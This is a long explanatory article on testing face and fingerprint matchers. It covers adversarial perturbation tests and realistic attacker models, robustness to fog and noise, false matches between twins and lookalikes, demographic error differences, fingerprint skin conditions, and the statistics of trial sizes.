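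Such a pair is possible because dim light and the perturbation test change images in different ways. Dim light might lower a pixel on someone's cheek from 140 to 50, a change of 90 steps, while a common budget allows 8. Pictures from dim rooms therefore lie far outside the region that the perturbation test searches, and A can be fairly stable inside that region and unreliable beyond it. A dim room is also very unlikely to produce the computed patterns that defeat B.

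### Which attackers need an invisible change

The perturbation error should influence the buyer only if someone would attack that way. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that the usual test doesn't match any realistic attacker. They found well over fifty papers on defences that used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image from the test data and may change it only within a small budget. Many of these papers cited security as their motive, so Gilmer and colleagues asked what real attackers are free to do, and distinguished five "action spaces".

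| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given image, with changes that nobody could detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given image, with any change that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks like a real input | Getting past a face blocklist while guards watch |
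| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen smartphone |

The stolen smartphone is the example closest to everyday authentication. A thief wants to get past face unlock on a phone that captures depth as well as a flat image. Nobody is watching, so what the thief puts in front of the camera can look like the thief, the owner or no one in particular. The thief has to find a suitable person or make a physical object, but Gilmer and colleagues treat that as a separate limit from how the input must look to people. The perturbation test, by contrast, assumes that the thief submits an almost exact picture of himself.

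In the blocklist example, a site has banned a group of people who need to get any one member inside. Cameras compare every visitor with the list, while guards make sure that faces are visible and watch for odd behaviour. The group can choose whichever member is easiest to disguise and use any make-up or prosthetics that pass for a real face. The disguise doesn't have to resemble the attacker's own face, because the guards don't know what the banned people look like. If nobody guards the entrance, the attacker doesn't even need to look like a real person.

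In this one-to-many search, the attackers want to avoid a match. Gilmer and colleagues reason similarly about a checkpoint, but there the attacker must match a particular person. They argue that a prosthetic mask that also fools the guard is a better choice than patterned glasses that fool only the software.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" looked for a real product, service or system in which an attack had to be indistinguishable from an original input, and found no compelling example. Subtlety often helps attackers, for instance because they can deny the attack or continue it longer before anyone notices. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can still try a visible one or start from a different picture, and the usual perturbation test allows neither.

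The size limit is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, yet it counts as a large change under the usual measures. Gilmer and colleagues showed how few attacks a small size limit covers by attacking what was then the best defence for images of handwritten digits. It had withstood changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without any knowledge of the model, they fooled it after a median of six tries by drawing a randomly placed line across the digit.

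In the simplest attack, the test set attack, the attacker submits an ordinary, unmodified image and hopes for an error. A zero-effort impostor does the same in authentication. Many defences against perturbations increase the error rate on ordinary images, which makes this attack more likely to work. But if the vendor of a login system resets the threshold to keep the false match rate (FMR) constant, strangers get in no more often than before. The false non-match rate (FNMR) rises instead, so owners are rejected more often.

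### Replies to the argument

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with his co-authors' view that a model which errs on a larger share of possible inputs should be easier to attack. He replied that an attacker cares more about whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. For example, a single step of the fast gradient sign method produces one specific image, a vanishingly small fraction of all possible images, yet most undefended models misclassify it.

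Goodfellow would choose between models by estimating how often an attacker will be present. In an example that the paper reproduces, one defence is worth its cost in ordinary accuracy only if attackers supply at least 7.1% of the inputs. The same calculation works for the two invented matchers. If q is the share of attempts that an attacker has perturbed, they do equally well when:

(1 − q) × 2.95% + q × 35% = (1 − q) × 2.2% + q × 95%

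This gives a q of about 1.2%. If a false rejection is equally bad whatever causes it, a buyer who expects a larger share of attempts to be perturbed should prefer A, but few phone owners would expect that many.

Enrolment photographs may be a case where an attacker does need a subtle change. Suppose Ana brings a digital photo of herself to an office that issues identity documents. She has altered it so that its embedding is close to that of her accomplice, Ben. A clerk checks that the photo shows Ana and stores it. Later, a camera system compares Ben's face with the stored photo and accepts him as Ana. They can't hand in a photo of Ben because the clerk would notice, so the photo has to look like Ana to the clerk and still match Ben's face.

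Deb and colleagues similarly note that masks and replayed videos may be conspicuous where human operators are present. Even so, the clerk's check is looser than the rules of a perturbation test. The clerk compares the picture with the woman at the counter and has never seen the unaltered file, so a change of lighting or some light retouching would pass. In Gilmer and colleagues' terms, the change must preserve the content and look unsuspicious, but it needn't be indistinguishable. Ana can also take a hundred photos of herself and use the one that is easiest to alter. A test with a budget of 8/255 and randomly chosen pictures would probably underestimate her chances. She could instead blend the two faces into a morphed photograph, which needs a different test.

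If an official photographer took the picture and someone later altered it in the database, an original exists. A person comparing the two by eye would miss an imperceptible change, but software comparing the files would detect a difference of one step in one pixel. The attack therefore needs an office that keeps originals but compares them only by eye, which is a narrow case.

An auditor testing enrolment has to include the processing that the office applies to the file. *RobFR* computes its attacks on faces that the tester has already cropped and resized. An office's software crops and resizes Ana's photo after she has altered it, which may spoil the pattern. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) uses the altered images as the enrolled photos and tests 11 set-ups, drawn from seven face detectors and four ways of resizing. For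 the new captures, it uses one randomly chosen photo of each of 300 people. It also describes an attack that computes the change over several crops and resizings, so that the pattern depends less on any one of them.

Exact pixel changes also matter because digital injection delivers them to the software intact. Kilany and Mahfouz consider computed perturbations more dangerous than masks or generated faces because such perturbations target the kind of network that current face systems use. They also doubt that attackers will often have white-box access, since designers seldom publish their models' parameters.

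Injection makes the attack feasible, but it gives the attacker no reason to keep the change small. To compute an impersonation, the attacker needs a picture of the target or the embedding of one, and an attacker who has the picture could often just inject it. Altering their own picture helps only if another check would catch them using the target's face, for example if a bank employee also speaks to the applicant on video. The employee would have no original to compare with the altered picture, so any natural-looking change would work. A tester concerned about injection should therefore allow much larger changes as well as small ones.

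Small perturbations are also worth studying without any attacker in mind. A tester needs to know the right answer for every test image, and a picture with an invisible change still shows the same person, so it is easy to produce new test cases without photographing or labelling anyone. Gilmer and colleagues accept this motive and consider any error found this way worth removing if possible. They say researchers first limited attacks to small perturbations as a toy problem, hoping that solving it would help with other problems. By their account it mostly hadn't, because the best defences trained directly against the test and did not hold up against other kinds of attack.

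### Does robustness carry over? Evidence from general images

The perturbation test would be a useful proxy for ordinary reliability, regardless of what attackers do, if training against perturbations also prevented failures in dim light or fog. Most research on whether it does uses classifiers that sort photos of animals, vehicles and other objects into categories.

The link is clearest for random noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a linear model, for which the error rate in noise determines how close the nearest error is:

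d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here d is the L2 distance from the clean image to the nearest error, σ is the strength of the noise, μ is the error rate under that noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 0.1 and μ is 1%, d is about 0.23. In a picture with 3,072 values, a typical noisy copy lies 5.54 from the original, more than 20 times as far as the nearest error. For a small face image with 37,632 values, that distance would be 19.4, or about 83 times d.

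Real networks aren't linear, but Ford and colleagues searched several classifiers for nearby errors and found them at roughly the distances the formula predicts. An error rate of 1% in noise therefore suggests that very small computed changes will succeed. A noise test that finds no errors isn't reassuring, because a few hundred noisy pictures would almost certainly miss an error rate of one in a million, and even that rate puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.48.

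Several published defences that other researchers had already shown to be ineffective also failed to improve accuracy under noise. An auditor can use a noise test as a simple check, and should be suspicious of a product that supposedly withstands perturbations but is no more accurate than an ordinary model under noise.

For other kinds of damage, the link is weaker and sometimes reversed. Ford and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier with an adversarially trained one. The table shows each classifier's accuracy in percent on small photos with simulated damage, averaged over five levels of severity.

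| Simulated damage | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shot noise, as in low-light photos | 59.3 | 82.8 |
| Blur, as through frosted glass | 51.1 | 80.2 |
| JPEG compression | 77.2 | 85.4 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 |
| Low contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 |
| Whole benchmark | 76.3 | 80.9 |

Adversarial training raised the overall score by 4.6 points but lowered accuracy in fog by 17.7 points. At the most severe loss of contrast, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 55.3%. A buyer who saw only the overall score would think the adversarially trained model was better everywhere, and could choose it for a door lock in a foggy town, where it might perform worse.

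Simulated fog is still a computed change to an existing photo. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, asked whether robustness to computed changes predicts accuracy on new, unmodified photos that people collected in a different way. They evaluated 204 classifiers in 213 test conditions. Better classifiers tend to do better on every test set, so they measured how far each one exceeded expectations:

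effective robustness = accuracy on the new photos − accuracy expected from its score on the standard test

They then compared effective robustness on the new photos with performance under computed changes. The correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none, was −0.05 for perturbation attacks and 0.24 for simulated damage such as noise and fog. How well a classifier withstood perturbations therefore didn't help predict whether it would exceed expectations on new photos. The attacks changed each pixel value by at most 2/255, and larger changes might have given a somewhat different correlation.

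One exception was a test that scored each model on the worst of about 20 nearly identical video frames, which is closer to a perturbation test than a new set of photos is. On two video collections, adversarially trained models did 6.7 and 4.9 points better than expected from their ordinary accuracy. But their ordinary accuracy was so much lower that they still did worse on these frames than models with the same architecture that hadn't had the training. On drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, one adversarially trained model did score higher, by 5.7 points. Only training on much larger and more varied data helped across several kinds of new photos, and the gains were small and inconsistent.

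Newer papers haven't overturned this conclusion. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) repeats the earlier finding that a model that copes with synthetic changes won't necessarily cope with natural ones, and *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats the two abilities as separate properties. *Generalist++* (2025) compares several forms of adversarial training on severely damaged pictures. The five established methods that used the larger of two networks scored between 74.8% and 77.4% on one benchmark, but because the comparison is among adversarially trained models, it can't show whether such training helps. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports a contrary result for audio. Whether the training helps seems to depend on the data and the kind of change, so a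 vendor can't assume it will help with faces.

### Evidence from face matchers

The most direct evidence on faces comes from *OODFace* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that adds simulated damage to standard sets of face pictures. *OODFace* tested ordinary and adversarially trained matchers on the same 6,000 pairs. The table compares three matchers with the same basic training objective. One was trained on images altered using projected gradient descent (PGD), and another used TRADES, a variant that balances ordinary accuracy against stability. The figures give the percentage of pairs that each matcher judged correctly, where guessing would score about 50.

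| Pictures | Ordinary training | PGD training | TRADES training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undamaged | 99.5 | 90.9 | 90.7 |
| Out of focus | 87.7 | 83.4 | 83.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 81.8 | 71.4 | 79.1 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 64.7 | 61.0 | 68.3 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 57.7 | 61.2 |
| Low contrast | 89.9 | 61.6 | 66.5 |
| Average over 20 kinds of damage | 91.2 | 78.6 | 80.6 |

The pattern resembles the one Ford and colleagues found. Defocus blur lowered the ordinary matcher's score by 11.9 points and the PGD-trained matcher's by only 7.4, so the training made the embedding more stable against blur. Fog lowered the ordinary matcher's score by 9.1 points and the PGD-trained matcher's by 33.2, which left the latter not much better than guessing. But the face matchers gained less from adversarial training than the object classifier did. An adversarially trained matcher scored higher than the ordinary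 one only in the row for salt-and-pepper noise.

A likely reason for the losses in fog and low contrast is that adversarial training teaches the network to ignore small differences in pixel values. The strongest contrast setting in *OODFace* shrinks these differences to a twentieth of their original size. An eyelid edge that differed from its surroundings by 100 steps then differs by 5, less than the 8 steps that a common training budget would teach the network to ignore. If this explanation is right, the same property that makes the matcher resist perturbations also causes these losses, and dim light could lead to similar ones.

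Adversarial training may not account for the whole gap, because the adversarially trained matchers were already about nine points worse on undamaged pictures and the two groups may have learned from different photos. Accuracy also combines false matches with false non-matches, and anyone designing a login needs to know which of them increased. Software produced the fog, so tests on photos of people in real fog are still needed. The drop is still large enough that it is unsafe to assume a matcher hardened against perturbations will be reliable in bad weather.

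Resistance to attacks is no evidence of reliability in fog, and *RobFR* suggests that a low error rate in ordinary use is likewise no evidence of resistance to computed attacks. Yang and colleagues attacked 15 ordinarily trained face matchers and found that highly accurate ones such as ArcFace were not substantially more robust to perturbations. The network's architecture affected robustness more than the training objective did, and larger networks were usually more robust. Adversarial training was the strongest defence they tried, but it reduced accuracy on unaltered faces.

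A face matcher that resists one attack may not resist another. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, a query-based attack succeeded less than 4% of the time against adversarially trained face matchers. Most of these matchers also resisted the paper's own attack, which generates whole faces instead of making small changes, but one did not. The paper suggests that the matchers that resisted it score faces very differently from the attacker's local model. If so, the attack may have failed only because it transferred badly.

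A perturbation test on the matcher alone also leaves out the rest of the system. Kang and colleagues sent noisy pictures to three commercial face services, and Tencent's rejected 48.9% of the pictures with Gaussian noise, often because it detected no face. An attack on the embedding network would not have revealed that failure, because it starts from a neatly cropped face.

None of these studies tested fingerprints. A learned fingerprint matcher might respond to adversarial training much as a face matcher does, but dry skin and worn ridges don't change a print the way fog changes a photo. A vendor who has hardened a fingerprint matcher against pixel changes still has to test it on dry and worn fingers.

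## Ordinary people and conditions that cause errors

Most face matchers accept a person's identical twin about as often as they accept the person. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2022) reports measurements of this from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory that tests matchers from companies and universities. The researchers set each matcher's threshold to give a false match rate (FMR) of one in 10,000 on mugshots of different people of the same sex. They then compared twins with each other, using 5,938 images of 698 pairs. The table gives error rates in percent for five of the best matchers.

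| Matcher | Genuine mugshot pairs rejected | Identical twins accepted | Same-sex fraternal twins accepted | Different-sex fraternal twins accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SenseTime 006 | 0.21 | 99.6 | 81.2 | 2.9 |
| SenseTime 005 | 0.21 | 99.6 | 79.0 | 2.9 |
| Paravision 010 | 0.21 | 99.5 | 78.3 | 4.4 |
| PSL 009 | 0.21 | 99.5 | 84.8 | 16.2 |
| Idemia 008 | 0.22 | 99.6 | 78.3 | 5.9 |

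These matchers are excellent by the usual measure, rejecting only about one genuine pair in 475, but they are roughly 10,000 times as likely to accept an identical twin as a stranger. Fraternal twins share half their genes, like other siblings, so siblings who are close in age may be mistaken for each other about as often as fraternal twins are.

The photos in the table may make the problem look slightly worse than it is. They come from a twins festival, where staff photographed both twins on the same day. Many pairs there coordinate their hair, make-up and clothes, as Zang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Revisiting Face Recognition for Monozygotic Twins*. But Hanaoka and colleagues also tested 152 pairs of same-sex twins from US travel and immigration records, mostly with webcam pictures in poor light, and the matchers could not tell those twins apart either. In both collections, scores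 were lower for older twins but still above the threshold.

Twins score about as high against each other as a person scores against their own older photo. Hanaoka and colleagues concluded that a threshold high enough to stop twins would reject owners at unusable rates. They also found that matchers with better general accuracy were no better at telling same-sex twins apart. A few matchers accepted fewer identical twins but also failed to match photos of the same person. In *Face Recognition*, a June 2026 NIST talk, Grother still listed twins as an exception to the technology's high accuracy.

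By Grother's figures, 0.7% of people in the US are identical twins and 2.4% are fraternal twins, 58% of whom have a twin of the same sex. About 2.1% of people, or one in 48, therefore have a twin whom a face matcher would probably accept.

### Could a matcher learn to tell twins apart?

Twins often differ in freckles, moles or scars. Hanaoka and colleagues suggest using such skin detail, but note that many networks first shrink or compress the picture, which removes it. Zang and colleagues tested whether current matchers use the marks that remain, using web photos of 80 pairs of celebrity twins cropped to the usual 112 × 112 pixels. In 43 of the pairs, a mark could distinguish the twins, but the matchers did not use it.

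Low resolution can't be the whole explanation, because some freckles are visible in the small pictures. A likely reason is that training sets contain few twins, so a network can tell nearly everyone apart without using freckles. Zang and colleagues consider using image generators to add pictures of imaginary twins to the training data.

The best matchers judged just over 76% of the celebrity pairs correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. This is compatible with NIST's 99.5%, because tests of this type normally use twins to set the threshold. If the errors were evenly split, a phone with that threshold would accept 24% of twins and reject its owner 24% of the time.

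It is unclear whether people tell twins apart better than software does. In one experiment that Zang and colleagues review, 25 people with unlimited time distinguished photos of twins from repeated photos of one person with 93% accuracy, often by using moles, scars or freckles. In another, a neural network beat nearly all of 87 students. Grother thinks people may do better than software on twins if the images are good enough. A bank that refers suspected twins to an employee should therefore give that employee large, sharp pictures and plenty of time. Software built for twins isn't yet a substitute. *AHAN* (2026), which proposes such software, says no method fully solves the problem in all conditions.

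### Strangers of similar age, sex and origin

Most people have no twin, but some strangers are much more likely than others to match them. The US Department of Homeland Security tested this in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), which evaluated systems that compare a selfie with the portrait on an identity document. The test involved 16 systems, 1,632 volunteers and three phone models, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*.

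The testers measured the false match rate (FMR) for volunteers paired at random and for volunteers of similar age, sex and race. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that the median system's FMR was 11 times as high for the similar pairs, and that only seven of the 16 systems kept the rate for those pairs acceptable. The article calls these comparisons spoof attempts, but they used another person's identity document without any mask or altered picture.

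According to Paravision's press release *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud*, the department's minimum standard was an FMR of 0.05% and its goal was 0.01%. Of the 16 systems, five met every standard goal, but only three met the 0.01% goal against similar impostors. Paravision was the only vendor to do both.

An average false match rate can hide a higher rate among similar people. Shufti, another vendor, reports 146 false matches in about 7.9 million comparisons (0.0018%) and 50 in about 250,000 comparisons of similar people (0.02%). If the larger set included the similar pairs, they made up 3% of the comparisons but a third of the false matches. Shufti says its result for similar people is within the rally's goal, but 0.02% is twice the goal that Paravision gives.

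Even the test with similar impostors may underestimate the risk, because it paired people by three broad characteristics. A thief with many stolen driving licences can pick the one whose photo looks most like him.

NIST's results by country of birth show that the same threshold protects some people much better than others. Grother's figures are for men aged 20 to 35 and come from one Innovatrics matcher, set to a threshold with a nominal false match rate of one in 33,000.

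| Country of birth of both men | FMR |
| --- | --- |
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 |
| India | 1 in 3,700 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 |

A Ghanaian man is about 15 times as likely to falsely match another Ghanaian man as a Polish man is to falsely match another Polish man. When one man was Polish and the other Ghanaian, the false match rate was about one in a million or lower. Random pairs include many of these easy comparisons, so their average false match rate looks reassuringly low.

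Error rates also vary with sex and age. In one-to-many searches, which compare a face with a whole database and so give a matcher many chances to err, one matcher returned a false match for about one in 16 East Asian women and one in 1,300 Eastern European men. These two groups differ in origin as well as sex. Verihubs, which sells identity checks, says the false match rates in NIST's results vary around a thousandfold across sex, age and region of birth. Apple warns that Face ID is more likely to make a false match among children under 13, whose distinct features may not have fully developed.

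Better photographs would not remove these differences. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes false matches mainly to similar anatomy and notes that they occur even in pristine images. Some groups' scores are higher overall, which can happen when the training data include too few of their faces. A network trained on few Ghanaian faces may not learn which features distinguish them, so it gives them similar embeddings. A bank in Accra should therefore set its threshold using comparisons among its own customers, because one based on a worldwide mix of faces would probably be too low.

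### When a face matcher rejects its owner

False rejections depend much more than false matches on how the camera captured the face. NIST gives the examples of a camera that underexposes dark skin or overexposes fair skin, and one that photographs very tall or short people from below or above because nobody has adjusted it. Each can raise the false non-match rate (FNMR) for one group even if the matcher works equally well on good pictures of every group. Better lighting or a movable camera may fix this, but would do little about the differences in false match rate.

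Grother describes a "capture envelope" within which face recognition should work. The head should turn no more than 5 degrees to either side, nod no more than 5 degrees and tilt towards a shoulder no more than 8 degrees. Leading matchers often work at much larger angles. Grother added his own 2004 portrait to a database of 12 million other people, and current matchers found it using a later photo of him in full profile. This test used only one person's face, so it does not show how often matching fails with profile photos.

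Matchers can also differ in which conditions they handle well. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE* reports that, in NIST's one-to-one test, a matcher from the company ROC had the fourth-lowest FNMR on mugshots but ranked 14th when one of the photos showed a face turned by 45 degrees or more. The second ranking is more relevant to a buyer whose door camera photographs people from the side.

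Poor captures can cause false matches as well. In Grother's results, both FNMR and FMR rose as faces turned further from the camera. Very small pictures can also cause false matches. A face of 32 × 24 pixels got a high score against a picture of a different person. Such a small picture contains little that could distinguish two people, but the network still produces an embedding from it. The quality check that makes someone retake a blurry selfie is therefore also a security measure, and a tester should try to get bad pictures past it.

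A scarf or sunglasses can also cause a false rejection by hiding features that appear in the enrolled picture. Matching only the visible part of the face lets more owners in, but it may also let in more strangers. Apple warns that using Face ID with a mask further increases the chance of a false match for twins, lookalike siblings and young children.

As a person ages, their face gradually scores lower against an old photo. Grother compares two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Matchers from 2024 and 2025 found a strong match, while two from 2014 failed to match them. To accept the pair, one of the older matchers would have needed a threshold so low that it would also accept 48% of strangers. An organisation that never updates its software may therefore reject people a current product would easily recognise.

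Teenagers' faces change fastest. In database searches ten years after enrolment, a 2024 matcher from Clearview AI missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men who had enrolled as young teenagers. It was most accurate for people who had enrolled between the ages of 30 and 60. A one-to-one check would have different error rates, but the same change in appearance affects it when it compares a selfie with an old identity photo. A phone can avoid much of this problem by updating its template after successful logins.

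Failures are far more common when people use a whole system on their own phones. In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues asked 3,991 people to photograph an identity document and take a selfie for each of five commercial products. The products rejected 10.5%, 14.3%, 14.6%, 15.8% and 53.1% of these genuine users. Even the lowest of these rates is 50 times the best matchers' rate of 0.21% on mugshots.

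The matcher may not cause most of that gap. Fatima and colleagues counted every rejection, including those by the document check, the image quality check and the test for a live person. In RIVR, some systems failed as early as cropping the portrait from the document, and three had an FNMR above 50%. According to Biometric Update, a researcher at the test facility thought configuration or image processing might explain why a few systems performed poorly on all three phones. A buyer who sees only the matcher's laboratory FNMR would not learn about these other failures.

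Two of the five products in the study by Fatima and colleagues performed equally well for all groups, within the margin of error. The product that rejected 15.8% of people overall had significantly higher rejection rates for Black participants and people with the darkest skin tones. Another had a significantly lower rejection rate for Asian American and Pacific Islander participants than average. These differences were smaller than the gap between the best and worst products. Verihubs cites a similar finding from NIST, that false non-match rates vary more between algorithms than between demographic groups. Choosing a good product is therefore the most effective way to reduce false rejections for everyone, but the buyer still has to check each group's rate.

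### Dry, wet, worn and partial fingerprints

A fingerprint reader is a sensible alternative to face recognition for someone with an identical twin. Ridge details form partly by chance before birth, so they differ even between identical twins. The FBI has collected face, fingerprint and iris data at a twins festival in Ohio for over 15 years. Identity Week's *FBI evaluates next gen AI biometrics through long term twins research* reports that twins' fingerprints remain distinct while their faces are difficult for matchers to distinguish, but it gives no error rates. The fingerprint differences also help only if the sensor captures them.

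Skin condition often prevents a fingerprint sensor from recording ridges accurately. A dry finger touches the sensor only in patches, so continuous ridges look broken and the software marks ridge endings that don't exist. Water fills the valleys between ridges, so neighbouring ridges appear to merge and the software marks false forks. Manual work and age can leave ridges so shallow that the sensor barely detects them, and a cut adds a row of false endings.

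A simple matching score shows how much damage this can do:

score = m² / (n₁ × n₂)

The match between two fingerprints can be scored as m² / (n₁ × n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of minutiae (ridge endings and forks) in the two prints and m is the number that agree. Suppose the enrolled print has 30 minutiae. A good capture that finds 27 of them and adds 3 false ones scores 27² / (30 × 30) = 0.81. A capture of a dry finger that finds only 20 and adds 12 false ones scores 20² / (30 × 32) = 0.42. With a threshold of 0.5, the fingerprint reader would reject the dry finger's owner.

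Dry skin mostly causes false rejections. The false minutiae it produces rarely get a stranger accepted, because they would have to appear in the same places as the owner's real ones.

Small sensors cause both kinds of error. A reader on the side of a phone captures only part of the fingertip, and two touches may overlap very little. If the overlap contains only 10 minutiae, missing 3 and adding 3 false ones lowers the score to 7² / (10 × 10) = 0.49, compared with 0.81 for the same mistakes on the full print. Even an owner with healthy skin can fail by touching the sensor with a different part of the finger.

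Phones store several partial prints at enrolment and accept a match with any of them, which gives both the owner and a stranger more chances to match. If a phone stores 12 partial prints and each comparison has a false match rate of one in 100,000, the chance that a stranger's single touch matches at least one is roughly 12 in 100,000, or one in 8,300. Attackers can exploit this with prints built to match many people.

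Public tests that isolate the effects of dry, wet or worn fingers on current phone sensors are much rarer than comparable tests for faces, so a buyer will usually have to ask the vendor for separate results on each condition. Those results should include failures to acquire as well as the FNMR.

### Why errors cluster in particular people

A worn fingertip or a twin affects the same person at every login, so errors don't fall evenly on all users. The speech researcher George Doddington and his colleagues gave animal names to four types of people, and *The Biometric Menagerie* (2012) describes how later work extended them to other biometrics:

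- Sheep match their own enrolment and rarely anyone else's.
- Goats often fail to match their own enrolment.
- Lambs have enrolments that other people match easily.
- Wolves easily match other people's enrolments.

In face recognition, wolves and lambs are often the same people, because swapping the two pictures doesn't change their cosine similarity. *Watchlist Risk Assessment using Multiparametric Cost and Relative Entropy* (2020) chooses both from the people with the highest non-mated scores.

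With even a few goats, the formula for independent retries greatly underestimates how many users fail repeatedly. Suppose 2.5% of users are goats who fail 80% of the time, and everyone else fails 1% of the time. The average failure rate is about 3%, and the goats account for two thirds of all failures. About one user in 78 would fail three tries in a row, compared with one in 38,000 if every user failed at the average rate. These numbers are invented, but an average FNMR of 3% is compatible with either situation.

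Researchers disagree about whether goats and wolves are lasting types of people. One difficulty is how researchers identify them. *Watchlist Risk Assessment using Multiparametric Cost and Relative Entropy* labels as goats the 15 of 568 people with the lowest mated scores. Someone always has the lowest scores, so this method would find 15 goats even if all the differences were due to luck. A better test is to repeat the trial and count how many of the original goats are in the bottom 15 again. If only luck were involved, the average would be 0.4 (15 × 15 / 568), so five or six would be strong evidence of a lasting problem.

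The evidence so far suggests that a person's type depends partly on the system. *Watchlist Risk Assessment using Multiparametric Cost and Relative Entropy* describes the effect as unstable and dependent on many factors, and notes that each biometric has its own goats and wolves. A person whose fingerprints often fail may therefore have no trouble with face unlock. *The Biometric Menagerie* found that membership in iris images also depended on the system's settings, and that describing the degree to which someone belonged to a type was often more accurate than classifying them as in or out of it.

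Both results are consistent with errors clustering in certain people. Someone who enrolled with a bad photo may be a "goat" (a user the system often fails to recognise) only until they enrol again, while a bricklayer with worn fingertips may fail on every reader he tries. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to record errors for each person, bring people back on another day, and repeat some of the comparisons with a new enrolment.

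Clustering also makes a large number of comparisons less informative than it looks. The nearly 8 million impostor comparisons in RIVR came from only 1,632 people, so a few lambs could have caused many of the false matches, and a different group of volunteers might have produced a noticeably different FMR.

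## How trials with real people estimate error rates

Testers can measure error rates on stored images, in staged trials with volunteers, or in live operation. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), the international standard for such tests, calls these technology, scenario and operational evaluations.

In a test on stored images, the tester runs matching software on a fixed collection of pictures. Every product gets the same pictures, so the results can be compared fairly, and anyone with the collection can repeat the test. The test can also be very large. NIST made 195 billion non-mated comparisons between two sets of about 442,000 portraits each. But nobody stands in front of a camera, so the test can't measure how often people fail to produce a usable picture, or whether a message telling them to move closer helps.

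The people in the test pictures must also be new to the software. Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination at the Operating Point*, tested a face matcher on a collection where most people also seemed to be in its training data. At a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million, it rejected 1.38% of genuine pairs. When they kept only the people who seemed to be new, it rejected 19.14%. Random subsets of the same size gave almost the same result as the full collection, so the smaller number of people wasn't the cause. Buyers should therefore ask what data a vendor trained on before trusting its results on public photos.

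In a staged trial, volunteers use the whole product, including the sensor, in a setting that imitates its intended use. The tester knows who everyone is and can record failed captures, but how realistic the result is depends on the staging. Because faces and fingers change, ISO/IEC calls for the time between enrolment and testing to resemble the time between enrolment and real use. The FIDO Alliance allows enrolment and testing in a single visit, so a false reject rate from its tests may understate how often the product rejects someone who enrolled years ago.

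In live operation the users and conditions are real, but the tester often can't tell which decisions were correct. If a door opens for someone claiming to be Ana, the log looks the same whether she is Ana or her sister. To measure the false accept rate reliably, the tester therefore needs another way to check who was there. Some products also log only the attempts that matched, which leaves out the false rejections.

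Some trials combine these designs. In the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration (RIVTD), the forerunner of RIVR, the US Department of Homeland Security had 1,633 volunteers take selfies on three phone models and photographed their identity documents. It then ran the vendors' software on the stored pictures. According to Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance*, no suitable collection of documents and selfies from the same people existed in 2023.

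### The rule of three

A matcher that makes no false matches in a trial may still have an FMR above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no errors in N independent comparisons is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 / N

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. A trial therefore needs about 30,000 independent comparisons with no false matches to support an FMR of 1 in 10,000.

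Even a good product will often fail that test. A matcher with a true FMR of 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 comparisons without an error. With a larger trial, testers can allow some errors and estimate the rate itself, not just an upper bound. By the rule of 30, a tester who observes at least 30 errors can be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the measured one. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, observing 30 errors takes about 300,000 comparisons.

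### Why 30,000 pairs are not 30,000 independent comparisons

Pairing each of 246 volunteers with all the others gives 246 × 245 / 2 = 30,135 comparisons. But each person appears in 245 of them, so a single lamb (someone whom others easily match) can produce several false matches that would be absent from a trial without that person. Using each person only once would avoid this but leave just 123 pairs. If none of those pairs produced a false match, the upper limit on the false match rate would still be 3/123, or 2.4%.

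The real value of the 30,135 pairs lies somewhere between these extremes. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, give a formula for the variance of a measured FMR. For G people and one comparison per pair, it implies:

effective number of comparisons = [G(G − 1) / 2] / [1 + 2(G − 2)ρ]

ρ is the correlation between the results of two comparisons that share a person. With 246 people, a correlation of 0.002 halves the effective number of comparisons, and a correlation of 0.01 reduces it to about 5,100.

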